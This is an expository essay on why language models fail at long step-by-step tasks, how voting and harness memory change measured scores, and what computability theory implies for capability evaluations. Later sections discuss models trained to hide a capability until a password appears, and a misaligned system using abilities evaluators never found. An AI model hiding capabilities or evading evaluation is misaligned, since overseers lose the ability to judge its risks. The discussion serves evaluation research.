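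In the Tower of Hanoi, a model can learn the individual step and still be unable to complete the task. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini, a strategy and a position and asked for the next move. It was wrong roughly once in 1,000 moves. With 20 disks the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so at that rate the chance of an error-free run is about 10^(−456).

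### Learning a search for Sudoku

Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku experiment tests learning directly, because a fixed algorithm wrote all the training data. The algorithm picks the empty cell with the fewest possible digits, tries the lowest, and backtracks when a cell has no possible digits left. The transformers learned to write out this search as a series of cells, each followed by its remaining digits. Plain models kept the whole search in their context. Summarising models wrote about 512 tokens, then a summary with the given digits and the current branch, and continued from the summary alone.

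The main comparison used models with 4 to 8 layers and 13 to 25 million parameters. Six layers were enough for the summarising model to learn the search well, and two further training runs gave similar results. Plain models of the same size failed on searches much longer than those in their training data. When the training data included searches of up to 16,384 tokens, the plain model also failed well before it reached that length. Brösamle and Eckstein tried three remedies:

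| Plain model trained on up to 16,384 tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 layers, 16-bit activations, 20 billion training tokens | Fails well before 16,384 tokens |
| The same with 32-bit activations | Fails in the same way |
| The same with 50 billion training tokens | Better on short searches, still drops sharply on longer ones |
| 8 layers, 16-bit activations, 20 billion training tokens | Nearly perfect up to 16,384 tokens |

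This agrees with their theorem, in which longer contexts require a larger network, and not with constructions in which they require more precision. The evidence is modest because a larger network helps with many kinds of learning problem, so the result would also fit other explanations. Brösamle and Eckstein say that showing six layers are too few would require longer runs with other training settings.

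The 12-layer summarising model described earlier was one of four models with 85 million parameters each. They differed in the longest search they trained on. Brösamle and Eckstein tested all four on 10,000 random puzzles as well as on the 100 hardest.

| Longest search in training (tokens) | Random puzzles solved | Hardest 100 solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 99.34% | 69 |
| 4,096 | 99.96% | 92 |
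| 8,192 | 99.97% | 91 |
| 16,384 | 99.95% | 94 |

The model trained on searches of up to 4,096 tokens thus handled searches more than 250 times as long. By comparison, the test strings of Delétang and colleagues were at most 12.5 times as long as their longest training strings. But however long a summarised search is, each of its segments is about as long as the segments in training, so the model only has to repeat a familiar task thousands of times.

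These scores also imply a very low error rate. If fatal errors occur at a constant rate per token, solving 92 of 100 puzzles of at least 1.09 million tokens means fewer than 8 such errors per 100 million tokens. gpt-4.1-mini can use up to 750 tokens to work out a Hanoi move, so one error every 1,000 moves is at least 130 per 100 million tokens, well over ten times as many. A small transformer trained on a single deterministic procedure can therefore be far more reliable than a general-purpose model that follows instructions in a prompt, so a high error rate is not inherent in transformers.

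### How errors multiply

If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and nothing repairs them, the chance of n correct steps in a row is p^n. When the error rate e = 1 − p is small, this is close to exp(−en), which falls to one half at about n = 0.69/e.

The number of moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with each added disk. To move the largest disk, the player has to move all the others out of the way first and then back on top of it. If D − 1 disks take M moves, then D disks take 2M + 1, which works out to 2^D − 1.

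| Disks | Moves | Error rate that gives even odds | Success if 1% of moves are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 2.2% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 0.27% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.068% | 0.003% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0.000066%, or 7 in 10 million | About 10^(−4577) |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% therefore increases the length at which a model has an even chance of finishing without an error from 69 steps to 693, even though the gain looks minor on a benchmark of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studies long execution with a synthetic task. Meyerson and colleagues cite it for finding that models fail at tasks with many steps even when the prompt contains a correct plan, and that small improvements on single steps greatly extend the length they can manage.

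The formula is only a first approximation. A model does better than p^n if it detects and corrects its mistakes, and worse if its error rate rises as its context fills up. Meyerson and colleagues expect such a rise in a model that writes a long solution in one go.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were all from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, but almost never with eight or more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models may face fundamental barriers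 to general reasoning.

A constant error rate per move also produces a sudden collapse, so a collapse is not good evidence for such a barrier. Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. If 1% of moves are wrong, success falls from 53% at six disks to 28% at seven, 8% at eight and 0.6% at nine. At nine disks, 25 attempts would probably all fail.

Shojaee and colleagues were also surprised that the models did no better when the prompt contained the solution algorithm. This would be expected if the models fail mostly by making errors in carrying out the steps, since supplying the algorithm doesn't prevent those errors.

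Other observations fit the formula less well. Claude made its first error after move 100 with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12. At a constant error rate of 1%, a single pair of runs could easily differ that much by chance. But if the difference holds on average, the error rate depends on the size of the whole puzzle. The models also wrote fewer reasoning tokens as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although most had plenty of budget left.

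In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs made up of a client and an agent have to cross a river in a small boat, and no client may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is present. Claude went wrong after about four moves, and it failed even with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, the model never learned the method well, and its failure on this puzzle has a different cause from its failure on the Tower of Hanoi.

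*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose acknowledgements credit the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the results do not support claims about fundamental limits of reasoning. One of its objections is that the models had to list every move, which made the answers long. The reply suggests that the models have some awareness of how much they can write.

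The arithmetic supports this objection only for large puzzles. With 12 disks, the 64,000-token limit allows about 16 tokens per move, and with 13 it allows about 8, which may not be enough even to list the moves. With eight disks it allows about 251, so the limit itself cannot explain why models failed there. But a model that expects a long answer might cut its work short before reaching the limit, which would also explain the drop in reasoning tokens.

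The reply also objects that automatic grading can fail to detect when a puzzle has no solution. In River Crossing, Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for more than three pairs. A classic result shows that such a boat cannot bring six or more pairs across under these rules, so a failure at that size is not evidence about the model's ability. The objection applies only to River Crossing, since the Tower of Hanoi has a solution for any number of disks.

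Its third objection is that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each of a thousand moves, whereas an 11-move River Crossing solution may require a search. The reply recommends accepting answers in other forms, to separate understanding an algorithm from carrying it out. For example, a model could write a program of a few lines that prints the moves for any number of disks. This would show that it can describe the method, but not that it can execute a thousand steps itself. Meyerson and colleagues defend the puzzle as a test of that second ability.

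*LEAD* (2026) returns to the Tower of Hanoi and to Checkers Jumping, another of the four puzzles, in which two rows of n pieces must swap places. Its answer format requires both the move and the resulting position, which distinguishes a badly chosen move from a good move whose result the model recorded wrongly. Checkers Jumping takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so its solution grows much more slowly than the Tower of Hanoi's, from 35 moves at n = 5 to 120 at n = 10. At an error rate of 1% per move, success would fall gradually from 70% to 30% over that range, without a sudden collapse.

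### Splitting the task and voting on each step

Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini by making a separate call for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Software then passed these on to the next call. The 20 disks have 3^20 legal arrangements, so a position can be stored in 32 bits.

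The next move depends on the previous one because a standard method for this puzzle alternates between two kinds of move. One shifts the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction, and the other is the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

Splitting the task this way keeps the context short, and Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. But any of the million separate calls could still fail, so they sampled several answers for each move and accepted the first answer to lead every other by k votes.

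The effect of this rule is easy to calculate in the worst case, where all wrong answers agree. Suppose the correct answer wins after j wrong votes and j + k right ones. A particular sequence of such votes has probability p^(j+k)·e^j. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and that sequence has probability e^(j+k)·p^j. The original sequence is (p/e)^k times as likely as the swapped one, whatever j is. Since every winning sequence has such a counterpart, the odds in favour of the correct answer are (p/e)^k to 1.

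If the error rate is one in 1,000, these odds are 999 to 1 for k = 1, and each additional vote in the margin multiplies them by 999.

| Required lead k | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | About 10^(−456) |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of k = 3 votes, and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This takes at least 3.1 million model calls, and few more, because the first three votes settle nearly every move. For a task of s steps, the lead has to grow only in proportion to log s, so the total number of calls grows as s·log s. At this error rate, increasing the lead by one vote is enough for a task a thousand times as long. If the votes on each move run in parallel, the running time grows only in proportion to s.

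Voting works best on short pieces of a task. If each call makes m moves, two answers agree only if all m moves match, and if each move is correct with probability p, the whole answer is correct with probability p^m. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost per move is then 1/p^(m−1) times that of single-move calls. At an error rate of one in 1,000, calls that make 10,000 moves would cost about 22,000 times as much per move. With 100 moves the increase is only about 10%, so the formula alone does not require splitting the task into single moves. The case for single-move calls depends on how quickly the model loses accuracy as its own output fills the context.

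The run tested only execution, because the prompt contained the strategy and people had already decided what counted as a step. Many real tasks don't divide so neatly into steps that each have one correct answer in a form software can compare, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how to find good divisions.

### When the same mistake comes up again

Voting relies on different samples making different mistakes. If the model gives the same wrong answer at some position more than half the time, extra votes make that answer more likely to win. One such position among the million would make the run fail, whatever the value of k.

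Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random moves, and it got no move wrong both times. At an error rate of one in 1,000, each test would contain about ten errors. The model therefore does not always fail at the same positions, but if one error in ten recurred, there would still be about a 37% chance that no move failed in both tests.

The full run revealed some correlation between errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both be wrong on only one or two of the million moves. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, often because the model kept going back over the same steps. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required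 format, and sampled another. This hardly changed the average error rate, since few answers were that long, but it removed many of the repeated errors.

One move still took 18 rounds of voting. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of one in 1,000, a run of this length would hardly ever need more than seven votes on any move. The model must have given far more wrong or unusable answers at that position than elsewhere.

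Schuurmans and colleagues avoided this problem by checking all 2,027 possible windows in advance with deterministic decoding, so they had no error rate to estimate. The Hanoi prompts contain a different position at nearly every move, and checking them all in advance would amount to solving the puzzle.

### An agent that remembers its mistakes

The agent that Qiao and colleagues tested on arithmetic also splits a task into small steps, but it does not use voting. In each round, the language model chooses an operator, software fetches the two numbers beside it, the model calculates the result in a separate call, and software writes it back. For 15/5 + 19/3, the first round changes the expression in memory to 3 + 19/3, and the agent ends with 28/3.

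The agent's advantage grew with the length of the expression. At 30 operators, its lead over the same model working alone was smaller with Llama3.1-8B (23 percentage points) and Qwen3-8B (18) than the 35 points reported earlier for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions it sometimes did no better, or worse, because every extra call is another chance to fail. These are small or mid-sized models, two of them with only 8 billion parameters. For GLM4.5-air, Qiao and colleagues also classified the errors on all 1,300 expressions:

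| Cause of failure | Model alone | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cut off or in the wrong format | 11 | 90 |
| Mathematical error | 341 | 126 |
| Total | 352 | 216 |

The model working alone had a smaller token budget, but only 11 of its failures were cut-off or badly formatted answers, so running out of tokens cannot directly account for most of the gap. Of the agent's mathematical errors, 60 came from choosing the wrong operator and 66 from calculating the wrong result. Qiao and colleagues stress that external memory does not remove such errors, since the software stores wrong results without correcting them and every later round builds on them.

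If the agent were equally likely to fail on every operation, its overall accuracy of 83.4% would mean it failed on about 1.8% of operations, and it would solve 58% of expressions with 30 operators. If errors were independent, requiring a lead of two votes on each operation would cut the failure rate to about 0.03%, and the agent would solve 99% of those expressions. Nobody has tested this, and many errors in choosing an operator may not be independent, because a model that misreads the order of operations once may do so every time.

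### What error correction adds to the theorems

The proofs that a network can simulate a Turing machine assume that every step is correct. If a real system gets each step right with a fixed probability p < 1, it gets n steps in a row right with probability p^n, so it will almost certainly fail on a long enough run. The theorems on analog noise described earlier establish a similar limit for recurrent networks. Those networks could not restore the digits of a deep stack once noise had blurred them, but a system that stores its state as text can compare several copies of the next state before it accepts one.

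With a fixed lead k, errors still accumulate over a long run. If the error rate is one in 1,000 and k = 3, the chance of a wrong step is one in a billion, so a run of many billions of steps will probably fail. Increasing the lead during the run can keep the total chance of an error small. Suppose the system uses k = 3 for the first million steps, k = 4 until step 100 million, k = 5 until step 10 billion, and so on. The chance of an error is about 0.1% in the first stage, 0.01% in the second and 0.001% in the third. The total over all stages is about 0.11%, even if the run never ends.

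Voting can therefore let a model with a known error rate run for any number of steps with a chosen chance of success, without changing its weights. The computation per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. This result requires the errors to be independent and the correct answer to be the most likely one in every state the run can reach. It also assumes that the software that counts the votes and stores the state makes no errors. On an ordinary computer, such errors are rare enough to ignore over a million steps, but they would need correcting in an endless run.

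## How measured capability changes with memory, harness and budget

With votes on every move, gpt-4.1-mini completed a puzzle that it would almost never finish alone, although its weights stayed the same. The memory a harness gives a model can matter just as much. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

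ARC Prize is a nonprofit that designs and runs benchmarks. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. People can solve all of the games. For each level, the score compares the model's number of actions with the median among people who completed that level. Astra's score of 62.7% is therefore not the percentage of games it won.

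### One model with two kinds of memory

The weights keep no record of a game in progress. The harness sends the model a series of requests during the game, and anything the model worked out earlier is lost unless the harness includes it in a later request.

ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward visible notes. The model writes these notes and selects which ones to keep for the rest of the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation gets long, it also replaces earlier material with a shorter version, a process OpenAI calls *compaction*.

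Suppose Astra has planned three changes to the mechanisms in a game, written in its shorthand as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". If the plan is in its notes, it survives under both harnesses. If the plan is only in its hidden reasoning, the Standard harness discards it after the request, and Astra has to work it out again before the second change.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

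| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

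The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so differences of a point or two within the Adapter column mean little, but the gap between the harnesses is at least 35.9 points at every effort level.

In the last row, the Adapter raised the score by 61.5 points even with effort set to none. At that setting there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so preserving it is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Compaction, or some other difference in how the two harnesses present the game's history, probably accounts for much of it. ARC Prize did not test the features separately.

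### Why ARC Prize compares models on the Standard harness

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, but the model must decide what to remember, which ARC Prize treats as part of the test. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Adapter instead measures how well a model performs with the memory its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both results under separate labels.

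Many reports of the launch compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scores came from different harnesses. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the like-for-like comparison, with both models on the Standard harness, is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still a very large gain, and it comes from a new model rather than a new harness.

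OpenAI had objected to the Standard harness before Astra's release. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI argues that models should keep their reasoning during a test because it trains and deploys them that way. The Adapter is also closer to the conditions for human players in one respect, since they remember what they were thinking one move ago. But if every developer supplies its own memory system, a difference between two scores may come from the memory systems rather than the models.

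### What the earlier harness forgot

In OpenAI's July experiment on the public set of games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and wrote about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

According to OpenAI, the official harness at that time discarded all private reasoning after each action, leaving the model with its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

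Most of that history is game screens written as grids of characters. A full screen has 64 × 64 cells, so at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold at most 42 screens. One of ARC Prize's replays of Astra runs past frame 700. A model that learned what a switch does from the tenth screen would no longer have access to that screen by the sixtieth.

When OpenAI kept the reasoning, the model spent less time thinking before each action, because it did not have to interpret the game again every turn. ARC Prize's data on Astra fit this explanation. On the 167 game and effort-level combinations that Astra solved under both harnesses, the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total.

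OpenAI has an interest in a test that gives its models higher scores, and its experiment covered only public games. But ARC Prize saw an effect in the same direction in its own runs with Astra on non-public games, which makes the basic finding hard to dismiss.

The theory is consistent with this gap but did not predict it. A system that keeps only the most recent part of its history must fail at any task that requires more information than it keeps. Under the Standard harness, however, Astra could carry notes forward, and these games do not require much storage. One of its notes reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". On a 64 × 64 grid, that takes 15 bits apart from the turn number: 12 for the position, two for the direction and one for whether the player is carrying something. A short page of notes could hold such a record for many objects, along with the rules of the game.

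No counting argument therefore explains why Astra scored only 62.7% with notes, since the theorems would also have allowed it to score 99.9%. More likely, Astra did not always write down what it would later need, or did not use its notes well. OpenAI's models learn to work with their earlier reasoning still available, so a harness that removes it puts them in an unfamiliar situation.

### When the harness brings its own skill

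A harness can also contain knowledge that people put there. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the technology news site The Decoder reported on a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-crafted harness. The model scored 97.1% on a known game environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The weights were the same in both cases, but the strategies in the harness did not carry over to the second game. The model's ability to read the screen or send commands was not the obstacle, since the harness worked so well on the first game.

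At launch, ARC Prize kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence without the human intelligence that goes into a system built for a particular task. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, because preserving reasoning and shortening a conversation are general features that contain no advice about the games.

Other harnesses let the model write and run programs. In one, PRO-LONG, Astra built a small set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter.

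Claude Opus 5 improved even more than Astra did. It scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but The Next Web reports that it cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports 99.95% for the same model. Its harness writes the current board to one file and appends it to another, which gives the model a complete log of the game that it can search and run its own scripts on. Because the harness provides both memory and code execution, it is unclear from the score how much each contributed.

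Computability theory does not explain why Astra wrote these tools. Once a system can run arbitrary programs, its computational power hardly depends on the model inside it, but a weak model with the same interpreter might never write a useful program.

### Larger budgets

Reasoning effort, a kind of budget, made more difference on the Standard harness than on the Adapter. On the Standard harness, going from low to maximum effort raised Astra's score by 45.2 points. On the Adapter, all six scores lie within 3.2 points of each other and are so close to 100% that more effort could barely improve them. A model without its earlier conclusions has to reach them again at each turn, so it makes sense that it would benefit more from extra reasoning.

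The Adapter runs became steadily cheaper as reasoning effort rose, and on the Standard harness the run at maximum effort was the cheapest of the six. This is probably because a model that thinks longer before each action needs fewer actions, and therefore fewer requests. More effort did not always raise the score, since Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. With only one run for each setting, we cannot tell how much of that is chance.

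On some tasks, the limit on total tokens matters more than effort per step. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had AI agents attack simulated computer networks, including a corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt increased progress by up to 59%. Progress grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, and the institute found no plateau within that range.

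With logarithmic growth, each gain still requires more tokens than the last. If going from 10 million to 100 million tokens adds four steps, those steps take 90 million extra tokens, and the next four take another 900 million.

Theory predicts part of this result. Some problems require a minimum number of sequential steps, and an agent that runs out of tokens before completing them cannot solve the problem. An attack also takes a minimum number of commands, however clever the agent is. But the theorems don't explain why progress should grow with the logarithm of the budget. One possible reason is that the obstacles differ widely in difficulty. An obstacle that an agent gets past once in 1,000 tries takes about ten times as many tries as one that it gets past once in 100. If each tenfold range of difficulty contains a similar number of obstacles, each tenfold increase in the budget lets the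 agent get past a similar number of new ones.

This also suggests that extra tokens would stop helping when the agent meets an obstacle it has no chance of getting past on any attempt. Repeated attempts help only if the agent can tell when one has worked. It can easily recognise a successful break-in, but it may not notice a mistake in a proof or a subtle error in a report.

A spending cap can change a measured score even if the model and harness stay the same. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs in the table cost more. If the limit had applied, each run would have had to stop early or use a cheaper setup.

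### Memory that lasts from one task to the next

The harnesses described so far preserve information within a single game. An agent can also keep what it learned from one task and use it in another, while its weights stay frozen.

In *ReasoningBank* (2025), Ouyang, Yan and colleagues gave agents a store of short written lessons. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded and extracts general advice from it, even if it failed. Before a new task, the system retrieves lessons from similar cases and adds them to the prompt. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, this raised the success rate of an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%.

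The gain is modest compared with those on ARC-AGI-3, but the lessons had to apply to new tasks. The agent without a memory is a clear control because it uses the same weights, so the extra 8.3 points depend on the memory. Without it, the model and the rest of its harness score 40.5%.

Stored advice can also lower accuracy. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that kept its advice in one long text and rewrote all of it after each task. In one rewrite, the model compressed 18,282 tokens into 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no stored advice. Their method instead adds and edits small separate entries, so that one bad rewrite cannot erase everything.

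At 17 bits per token, 122 tokens can hold about 2,000 bits, while the original text could hold about 311,000. The counting argument from the theory of finite memory implies that such a rewrite must make many different texts indistinguishable. It does not show whether the lost details were useful, or explain why the agent would do worse than with an empty store. That would require the remaining advice to be misleading or the model to use it badly.

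Agno, a company that makes agent software, reported a more dramatic result in its August 2026 article *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*. Agno let GPT-5.6 write down what it learned from the games, then gave the notes to a smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Player | Score | Output tokens per game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with stored notes | 100.00 | 80,000 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash without notes | 37.33 | 195,000 |
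| Gemini 3.7 Flash with GPT-5.6's notes | 96.42 | 65,000 |

In the second row, the memory is empty. Gemini's weights are the same in the second and third rows, so the notes made a difference of 59 points. The weights alone did not contain that skill, at least not in a form that Gemini could use within the game. The notes are not enough on their own either, because Gemini still has to read them, recognise the situation and choose the right action.

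How much of the score is due to Gemini depends on what the notes contain. Advice such as "test each control once before making a plan" would help with any game, but the model would still have to work out most of the solution. If the notes listed winning moves, the model would only have to copy them. The scores alone do not show which happened. A better test would store notes from one group of games and measure performance on another. The drop from 97.1% to 0% with Opus 4.6 shows how different the result could be. Agno also measured the scores itself, on games that anyone can study in advance.

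As theory suggests, notes can help a network with frozen weights. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts actions, and a player who does not know a game's rules has to use some actions to discover them. Accurate notes on the same game make those actions unnecessary, so they should raise the score of any model able to follow them. Theory does not predict the same gain for lessons that have to transfer to different tasks.

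### Gains without retraining

Researchers were measuring such improvements before agents had elaborate memories. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed methods such as better prompts, access to tools, programs that call a model repeatedly, and choosing the best of several answers. To compare these methods, they estimated each one's *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how much more training computation would produce the same improvement.

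Suppose a model scores 60% alone and 70% with a calculator. If a model trained with five times as much computation scores 70% without the calculator, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5. Most of the methods in the review had a gain of more than 5, and some had more than 20. These estimates were based only on published results. Some of the methods also involved fine-tuning, a short period of further training that changes the weights, so the review does not isolate the effect of a model's surroundings.

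The 2026 comparisons isolate the harness's effect better because they run the same weights under two harnesses, but that effect is harder to convert into an equivalent amount of training compute. For Astra, the conversion would require a model that scores 98.6% on the Standard harness, and Astra's 62.7% was the highest score on that harness when ARC Prize published it. The theory of what networks can express doesn't provide a way to make this conversion either, since it doesn't cover how much training a network needs to reach a given score.

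The size of the gain also depends on the model. Retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, and the Adapter added 35.9 points to Astra's score on the semi-private games at maximum effort. These figures are not directly comparable because the sets of games differ. With the Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. GPT-5.6 Sol, with similar memory, still scored about ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

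## What universality implies for capability evaluation

Evaluators test models to find out what they can do, often before a company releases them. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a commonplace that such tests bound capability only from below. A success proves that the model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers went about it the wrong way. The work of drawing out what a model can do is called *elicitation*, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that there is no principled way to tell whether it has gone far enough. The universality theorems seem to turn this practical difficulty into a mathematical certainty:

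1. A network with frozen weights can be universal if its memory can grow.
2. Deployed models have such memory.
3. So for every computable task, some content of that memory makes the system perform it.
4. Any test covers finitely many prompts, harnesses and budgets.
5. So no test sets an upper limit on what the frozen model can do.

Qiu and colleagues, and Li and Wang, prove versions of premise 1 for transformers they designed by hand. A trained model has to be checked, as Schuurmans and colleagues did for Gemini 1.5 Pro by testing it on every rule of a universal system. Most strong current models would probably pass, since they only need to find short rules in a prompt without error.

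Whether a deployed model has memory that can grow depends on its context manager. By the classification of Cui and colleagues, a chat product that only summarises old text is a finite automaton. A coding agent that can save and reopen files has memory up to the size of the disk, which is close enough to premise 2 for most purposes. Even a chat product gains external memory if a user copies notes out of the chat and pastes them back when the model needs them. An evaluator therefore cannot tell whether premise 2 holds by examining the model alone.

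### Who writes the program

Premise 3 is much weaker than it sounds, because it states only that suitable memory content exists. Nobody knows whether TC0 = P, but the question has a definite answer. One of the two prompts "Answer yes" and "Answer no" therefore makes any working chatbot answer it correctly, regardless of its mathematical ability.

The same goes for dangerous tasks. If a computer network has a weakness and responds the same way every time, some fixed list of commands will break into it. A system with that list in its memory can break in just by copying it out. Finding the commands is the part that takes skill, and an evaluator usually wants to know whether the model could have done that.

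Memory content can also unlock a skill that the weights already contain. *The Elicitation Game* studies this case with models trained to hide a capability until the prompt includes a password. The password contains no instructions for the task, so a model that succeeds after reading it must have had the skill already. Most real prompts fall between a password and a complete solution, and a test result is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the solution the prompt supplied.

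The risk determines who might supply the missing content. Barnett and Thiergart note that for misuse, evaluators only have to consider what people can get out of the model. A misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that human evaluators never discovered. In that case the model would write its own program, much as GPT-6 Astra wrote its own tools for the ARC-AGI-3 games. An evaluator can test for this by starting the model with an empty memory and giving it enough time to fill that memory.

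### A search through every program

Li and Wang point out that nobody needs to supply a task-specific program, because a transformer could run *universal search*, a method Leonid Levin published in 1973. Universal search solves problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a proof or a plan, by trying every possible program.

In round k, the search runs each program of length l, up to k bits, for 2^(k−l) steps and checks its output. In round 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. If no program is the beginning of another, round k takes at most 2^k steps in total. A program of l bits that produces a solution and has it checked within t steps succeeds by about round l + log2 t. Ignoring the overhead of running one program inside another, the search therefore takes on the order of 2^l·t steps.

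The factor 2^l depends on the program but not on the size of the problem, which is why Li and Wang can describe the search as matching the fastest possible algorithm "in an asymptotic sense". But for a program of 100 bits, about what it takes to store a 12-letter word, the factor is about 10^30. If that program solves a problem in a million steps, the search takes about 10^36 steps, which would last some 40 billion billion years at a billion steps per second. A transformer that made one error per billion steps would make about 10^27 errors during the search.

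Li and Wang conclude that a constant-size transformer can in principle have "a form of general reasoning ability". Universal search removes the need for a human programmer, but any universal machine can run it, so their conclusion does not help an evaluator tell a capable model from an incapable one.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A finite set of tests can sometimes bound a system's capability. Schuurmans and colleagues needed only 2,027 tests to establish how their system would behave on infinitely many inputs, because those tests covered every window that could occur. To get from premise 4 to the conclusion, we therefore need a reason why evaluators cannot always find such a shortcut.

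No program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for any program P and input x, whether P halts on x. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D halts. When D is given its own text, it therefore halts if and only if H outputs that it doesn't, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

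In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. *Rice's theorem* states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. Suppose the property is printing a working cyber exploit on some input. For any program M and input x, we can write a program Q that first runs M on x without printing anything, then prints a known exploit. Q prints the exploit if and only if M halts on x. A checker that was right about every such Q would solve the halting problem.

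A universal system with frozen weights can run any program Q stored as text in its memory. Therefore, if the memory can grow without limit and the run has no time limit, no algorithm can correctly predict for every possible memory content whether the system will ever produce an exploit.

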